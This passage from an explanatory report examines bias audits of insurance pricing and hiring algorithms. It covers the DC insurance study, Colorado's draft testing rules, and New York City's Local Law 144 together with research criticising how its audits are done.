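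DISB allowed a factor if a layperson could see a plausible link between it and losses, or if DISB expected no strong correlation with race. Marital status does not clearly meet either condition. DISB had named it as a possible proxy for race, and Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024) reported that 51% of white people and 29% of black people are married. Without marital status as a factor, the remaining gap might have been larger.

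DISB set no threshold for an acceptable gap, so no insurer passed or failed. It suggested that a later rule could require action from insurers with above-median gaps, or set a limit that became stricter each year.

### Losses reverse the result

ORCAA could match premiums with claims for only 237,595 policies, all from 2019 and 2020. The averages for these policies differ slightly from those above.

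| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | 0.36 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 0.60 |

Black drivers' average losses were 2.38 times those of white drivers, while their premiums were 1.44 times as high. On average, they paid $314 more and cost insurers $355 more in claims. On the measure ORCAA had proposed in 2022, white drivers therefore got the worse deal. Insurers would have had to raise black drivers' average premium to about $1,690 to bring the group's loss ratio down to that of white drivers.

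DISB focused on premiums because consumers care about the price they pay, and because the premium data were more complete and easier to compare across insurers. These are reasonable grounds, and DISB also published the loss ratios. But which group appeared to be at a disadvantage depended on the choice of outcome.

The loss ratio also has a weakness as a measure of fairness, because claims depend on more than how well people drive. DISB pointed out that wealthy drivers can pay for some damage themselves instead of claiming, and are more likely to have off-street parking and good roads. But it went too far in writing that there was no evidence that black and Hispanic drivers were more accident-prone. Its own data showed more at-fault accidents among black drivers and more than twice as many claims, though DISB lacked evidence about the cause.

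### What the study left out

DISB had not collected credit scores or car values. The Consumer Federation of America found that drivers in the District with clean records paid an average of $557 a year if their credit was excellent and $1,306 if it was poor. It also reported that 21% of black consumers had credit scores below 620, compared with 5% of white consumers. Credit is therefore a likely cause of part of the gap, but these figures do not show whether people with poor credit pay more than their claims would justify.

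DISB might not have accepted credit scores as an explanation even if they had been available. At a congressional hearing in 2023, an insurance association's representative said studies had linked credit scores to hard braking and acceleration. DISB replied that it would accept hard braking itself as a factor, but that an insurer using a proxy for it should have to consider a balancing test. The car's value is easier to defend as a factor, since expensive cars usually cost more to repair or replace, and the lack of car values is a more serious flaw in the $271 figure than the lack of credit scores.

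DISB also had no claims from before the three years covered by its premium data, and it could not follow drivers who changed insurers. It estimated that each claim added about $30 to the next premium and concluded that claims could not explain much of the gap. But the regression already accounted for the driver's previous premium, which would include any surcharge for older claims. The $30 therefore measures only the latest increase and is probably too low to support that conclusion.

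### Insurers, actuaries and consumer advocates

The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) objected that DISB had not defined "harm", and argued that charging one group more on average is not harm in itself. It also criticised ORCAA for sorting driving records into only three categories, when insurers usually add a surcharge for each accident or conviction. The Academy wanted the study to consider mileage, deductibles and whether a policy covered only liability to others, all of which can change a premium substantially.

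DISB accepted some of this. In the final report, it called the factors "explanatory" instead of "causal", as the Academy had suggested, and explained what ORCAA had done when names or addresses were missing. It kept the three categories because insurers recorded driving histories too differently to be combined otherwise, and it did not include the additional factors.

Insurers said the study had cleared them. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association told Carrier Management that every group that paid more also had more claims and higher losses. The averages in the table above support this. NAMIC (2024), the association of mutual insurers, called the methodology flawed but said it still did not support the idea of unfair discrimination.

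DISB replied that it had not been doing an actuarial study. It had approved all of these rates under a law that forbids excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory ones, but it also considered itself responsible for a market that works well for the District's residents. For the same reason, it has long barred insurers from basing rates on where in the District a driver lives. It added that no insurer had reported checking whether a rating factor was correlated with race before using it.

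The Consumer Federation of America read the draft as "clear evidence of unintentional bias". The data can't establish that, because a gap in average premiums could come from bias, differences in risk or both. The federation's request for a study of credit, education, occupation and home ownership was sounder, since those factors had prompted DISB's project.

In DISB's *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (2024), the department proposed to develop a balancing test and to study why claims differed between groups. As of May 2026, DISB's project page contained neither a balancing test nor proposed legislation, but the page may be out of date. Its latest entries were comments from July 2024, and it did not list the final report.

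### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado went further in 2021 by passing SB21-169, a law on discrimination through insurers' data and algorithms. The act treats a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group as unfair if it exceeds the reasonable correlation with losses and costs. Mayer Brown described this as a balancing test. The state's Division of Insurance hired ORCAA to help carry out the law, according to a press release in State of Reform. The division began with life insurance.

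In September 2023 the Division released a draft rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. The draft does not name ORCAA, but its steps resemble Explainable Fairness. A life insurer would infer applicants' race with BIFSG and compare approval rates, controlling only for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. A difference would count if it was at least 5 percentage points and its p-value was below 0.05, the significance level HireVue used. For prices, the difference would have to be at least 5% of the average premium per $1,000 of cover, with the same p-value threshold.

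The first threshold could miss a serious disparity. If an insurer rejected 4% of white applicants and 8% of black applicants, black applicants would be twice as likely to be rejected, but the test would end because the gap was only 4 percentage points.

An insurer over the threshold would have to find the cause by running a regression on all its variables twice, with and without race. If the coefficient of any external variable, such as a credit score, changed by any amount, the draft deemed that variable unfairly discriminatory and required the insurer to fix the problem. Coefficients usually move a little when a related variable enters a regression, so almost any external variable correlated with race could fail, however well it predicted deaths. This step was much stricter than ORCAA's balancing test, which would have taken that accuracy into account.

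The life insurers' association presented its own draft in June 2024 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). The Division has adopted neither draft, but in October 2025 it extended a separate rule on governance to car and health insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have procedures for detecting racial discrimination and to correct any they find through the Division's tests.

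Those official tests do not exist yet, five years after the law passed, although Colorado's insurers already have a duty to correct discrimination. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance still expected life insurers to describe their testing in reports due after that year (*Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, 2025). In June 2026, it dropped that deadline and waived the requirement for life, car and health insurers until it adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

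### Work for attorneys general

State attorneys general can also compel companies to produce data and sue them over what it shows. The best-documented example is O'Neil's calculation of a payday lender's interest rates for Illinois, but she did it before founding ORCAA. ORCAA does not describe its work for attorneys general, and the Colorado press release lists the Illinois office as a client without details. These cases have no public record comparable to the DC report from which to judge the firm's methods or results.

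### O'Neil's advice to actuaries in 2026

O'Neil returned to the DC study in her talk at the Casualty Actuarial Society's 2026 spring meeting. Nibbelin reports that O'Neil presented Explainable Fairness as a way to negotiate which disparities are acceptable, without a single mathematical definition of fairness. She said the premium gap between racial groups often persists after accounting for age, vehicle type and gender. In her experience, judges and regulators prefer factors that people can control or that relate directly to risk, so the hardest negotiations are over geography and credit scores. She urged actuaries to take the lead in defining fairness rather than wait for regulators.

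She also warned against simple explanations, citing graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. O'Neil argued that the overall disparity and the parity within departments were both true.

The DC figures could hide a similar pattern, because the study pooled all the insurers and did not control for which one each driver chose. For example, one insurer might charge everyone $600 and another $1,200. If 80% of white drivers and 40% of black drivers used the cheaper one, white drivers would pay $720 on average and black drivers $960, even though neither insurer charged the two groups differently. DISB could have checked for this by comparing premiums within each insurer. Black drivers would still be paying more, but the gap would call for a different remedy, such as helping them find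 cheaper cover. DISB did find that agents gave lower quotes than other sales channels and that black customers were less likely to use agents.

O'Neil also argued that insurers should balance pricing individual risk against the public benefit of spreading it, because very precise pricing can make insurance unaffordable for those who need it most. On this view, black drivers' higher losses do not alone determine how much they should pay. The loss ratio that ORCAA proposed in 2022 is hard to reconcile with that position, since by that measure, prices are fair when each group pays roughly in proportion to its losses.

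## New York's bias-audit law and the argument over audit standards

New York City chose a different arrangement from Washington and Colorado. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tools and publish the results, but the employers or their software suppliers choose and pay the auditor. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) describe the law as the first attempt at an auditing regime for commercial machine-learning systems.

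### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about job applicants or employees up for promotion, but only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The department kept this wording despite the New York Civil Liberties Union's warning that an employer could use two tools, weight them equally and avoid the law for both.

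The law applies to jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, and to remote jobs linked to a city office. It exempts software used to search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates.

An auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors.

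The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from selection rates if the tool selects people, or from the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants if the tool gives scores. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. In the department's worked example, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

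The median is an odd cutoff for auditing a scoring tool, since few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for women at that cutoff is 0.25.

Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website before using the tool. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

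The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in its guidance to employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws still forbid discrimination, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

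A single pass mark would have had faults too. Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed one out in the public comments on the draft rules, collected in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% break the four-fifths rule even though they differ by half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% satisfy it despite a gap of 19 points. But the city could have required employers with low ratios to explain them, as ORCAA's Explainable Fairness procedure does.

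### ORCAA's service and the ban on inferred data

ORCAA offers these audits to employers and vendors. It runs them on Pilot, a cloud platform that prevents ORCAA from seeing candidates' personal details and the client from seeing ORCAA's guesses about individuals' race or sex. ORCAA provides a mock report on a fictitious company, NewCo, and its fictitious ToolX to show what a client would get. ORCAA's website lists no real Local Law 144 audit that the firm has published.

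If a client has no data on race or sex, ORCAA offers to infer it. The final rules do not mention inference, but the department's guidance prohibits it: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." ORCAA's estimates could still help an employer check its tool privately, but they cannot supply the ratios the law requires.

The ban has some justification. Liz O'Sullivan, who had criticised HireVue's press release, told the city on behalf of the auditing firm Parity that the usual methods work only where neighbourhoods are segregated. She wrote that a New York zip code might have as many black John Smiths as white ones. She preferred to survey candidates after they applied, though she expected few to answer.

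The city's alternative may be worse. An employer that does not collect demographic data can use "test data", for which the department has set no requirements. The employer can therefore base its audit on invented applicants, even though it cannot use demographic estimates for real ones.

### How pooled data can hide a gap

An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers use it with opposite results:

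| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 (men) |
| Pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both employers could publish the pooled ratio of 1.0. The rules let an employer rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. An employer with three years of its own data, enough for a separate audit, may still choose the pooled one. The employers can also be hiring for different kinds of jobs. O'Sullivan had warned the city about this, giving the example of a tool that is fair in hiring nurses but discriminatory in hiring engineers. The department could have prevented it by requiring each employer with enough data to publish its own ratios beside the pooled ones.

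### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public archive, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, then copied the results into one dataset and checked each entry against the original. Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI produced more than half of the reports.

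About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it may not cover tracking software and employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a problem that Wright and colleagues (2024) called "null compliance". An employer with a poor audit result also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

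Of the audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. The audits therefore revealed some disparities, even though the law required nothing further of employers.

The figures were often unreliable. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, as the rules require. Test data appeared in 16% of reports. One auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, and another's test data gave every group the same selection rate. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying results, so readers could not tell how much each employer's hiring had contributed.

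Missing data was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

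For example, if a tool selects half of white applicants and 45 of 100 black applicants, the ratio is 0.90. If 50 more applicants did not state their race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

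Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report how the tool treated the unknown applicants. If it selected 25 of the 50 in the example, the range narrows to between 0.72 and 1.12.

### Weak enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, had already concluded that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

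In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on compliance. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

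Jacob Appel filed ORCAA's comments on the draft rules in October 2022, before enforcement began. A year later, O'Neil mentioned the law in her statement to the Senate forum as one response to harmful AI, but did not assess it. The law can be assessed against her OECD note of June 2023, in which she advises regulators to name the harm, define how to measure it, and decide who must be audited and how often. New York settled all of these. She also advises regulators to decide what result is acceptable and what happens if a company falls short, which New York did not settle.

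### Audit-washing and Engler's proposals

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company is following norms or laws. HireVue's press release drew a similar charge. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no audit in which it had failed a tool.

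To prevent this, the German Marshall Fund wants clear answers about who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it is happening and how the auditor will judge the results. Its main example shows that an independent auditor is not enough. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, hired Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead a review of its civil rights record. The final report, in July 2020, was severe and called the company's decisions to leave up some of Donald Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted, and it had no obligation to do so.

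Alex Engler made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. He argued that under a clear set of standards, ORCAA's work for HireVue might count only as a case study or review. His proposals differ from New York's law on almost every point in dispute:

| Question | Local Law 144 | Engler's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Employer or vendor, on any terms | The client may pay, but before it sees the results, and may have no other financial ties to the auditor |
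| Who picks the scope? | The city sets the ratios; the employer decides whether its tool is covered | The auditor examines a representative sample of models |
| Who sees the data? | No right of access for the auditor | The auditor has unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and models |
| Who publishes? | The employer posts a summary | The auditor reports independently, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets |
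| What is the standard? | Prescribed calculations, no pass mark | Common professional standards, backed by government oversight and civil liability |

Paying the auditor in advance would stop a client from withholding the fee over a bad report, but the auditor would still want next year's contract, since New York employers need a new audit every year. Of the 13 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could follow from 2023 to 2024, almost all had the same auditor in both years.

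Companies also pay their financial auditors, so Engler's comparison with accounting suggests that liability matters more than who pays. A negligent accountant can be sued and has to show that the work met detailed standards, while an algorithm auditor who clears a discriminatory tool normally faces neither risk.

His rule against other financial ties would also mean that a client could no longer hire ORCAA both to audit a system and to advise on governance or design a monitoring system.

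### Cockpits and checklists

O'Neil agrees that audits need thresholds and consequences, but she does not think one list of tests can suit every algorithm. In her OECD note, she argued that regulators cannot spell out in detail what makes an algorithm accountable. She uses the analogy of a cockpit, where the dials depend on the aircraft.

In her Senate statement, O'Neil said auditors should inspect a system before it is used and help design the cockpit that its operator will watch afterwards. Helping with the design makes it harder for an auditor to be independent, since the firm would later be judging its own work. O'Neil's recommendation that outside auditors test the cockpit partly meets this concern.

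She also matched ORCAA's methods to the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The Ethical Matrix would map risks, Explainable Fairness would measure some of them, and the cockpit would help manage them. ORCAA was an inaugural member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST convened, but neither the membership nor O'Neil's comparison makes ORCAA's methods an official standard.

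Her opposition to checklists is compatible with Appel's complaint, during the HireVue dispute, that auditors lacked legal standards, if the law sets a standard for each use. HireVue made both arguments in its comments to New York, objecting to a "one size fits all" approach while asking for clearly defined audit criteria. O'Neil's example for student loans is that average interest rates should differ by less than one percentage point between racial groups, after accounting for credit scores. A regulator could write that into a rule that any competent auditor with the data could check, though the same rule would be useless for hiring.

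Her argument also does not rule out a checklist for auditors. Whether a client may suppress a report or refuse access to data does not depend on what the algorithm does, so most of Engler's rules on independence could apply to every audit.

A city cannot design a separate set of tests for each employer, so it needs standard tests for a whole sector, and companies can exploit any gaps in those tests. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that New York's law gave bad actors room to cherry-pick.

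### Why O'Neil points to the Meta settlement

O'Neil's preferred example of a workable standard is the Justice Department's settlement with Meta. The department sued after federal housing officials found that Meta's advertising algorithms used protected characteristics to skew who saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the bias and to meet a schedule of targets.

The settlement has the parts that O'Neil wants in an audit policy: a named harm, a statistical measure of it, regular reports and thresholds. *Algorithm Audits*, a set of slides for California's Assembly in May 2025 that uses ORCAA's methods, presents it as a case study. The slides describe a comparison between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest amount of one distribution that has to move to turn it into the other.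 Suppose the eligible audience is 50% white, 30% black and 20% Hispanic, and the actual audience is 62% white, 20% black and 18% Hispanic. Matching them means moving 12 percentage points from the white group to the other two, so the distance is 0.12 if all moves count equally. The targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks the results.

This is much stronger than New York's law, because Meta has to reach a target as well as publish a number. But if an advertiser's own choices exclude most black users from the eligible audience, the two audiences can still match perfectly, giving a distance of zero. The settlement also took a federal investigation and a lawsuit against one company, so it is a better model for what a rule should require than for how to enforce one against thousands of employers.

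O'Neil recommends a similarly narrow approach to general-purpose AI. One of her examples for the Senate was a chatbot on an eating-disorder organisation's website that began giving diet advice. An auditor could send such a chatbot questions from people with eating disorders and count the harmful answers. A good result would not show that the same model was safe as a tutor, and the test would miss any harm that nobody thought to test for.

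In 2023 O'Neil told the Senate forum that AI systems would always make mistakes, but that there was "a reliable way to assess the safety of a given AI system". By May 2026 she was also discussing how audits can create a false sense of security, in the Lawfare interview *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026). O'Sullivan had given New York an example of that danger in 2022, when he said that a hiring tool that guesses at random can have excellent impact ratios.
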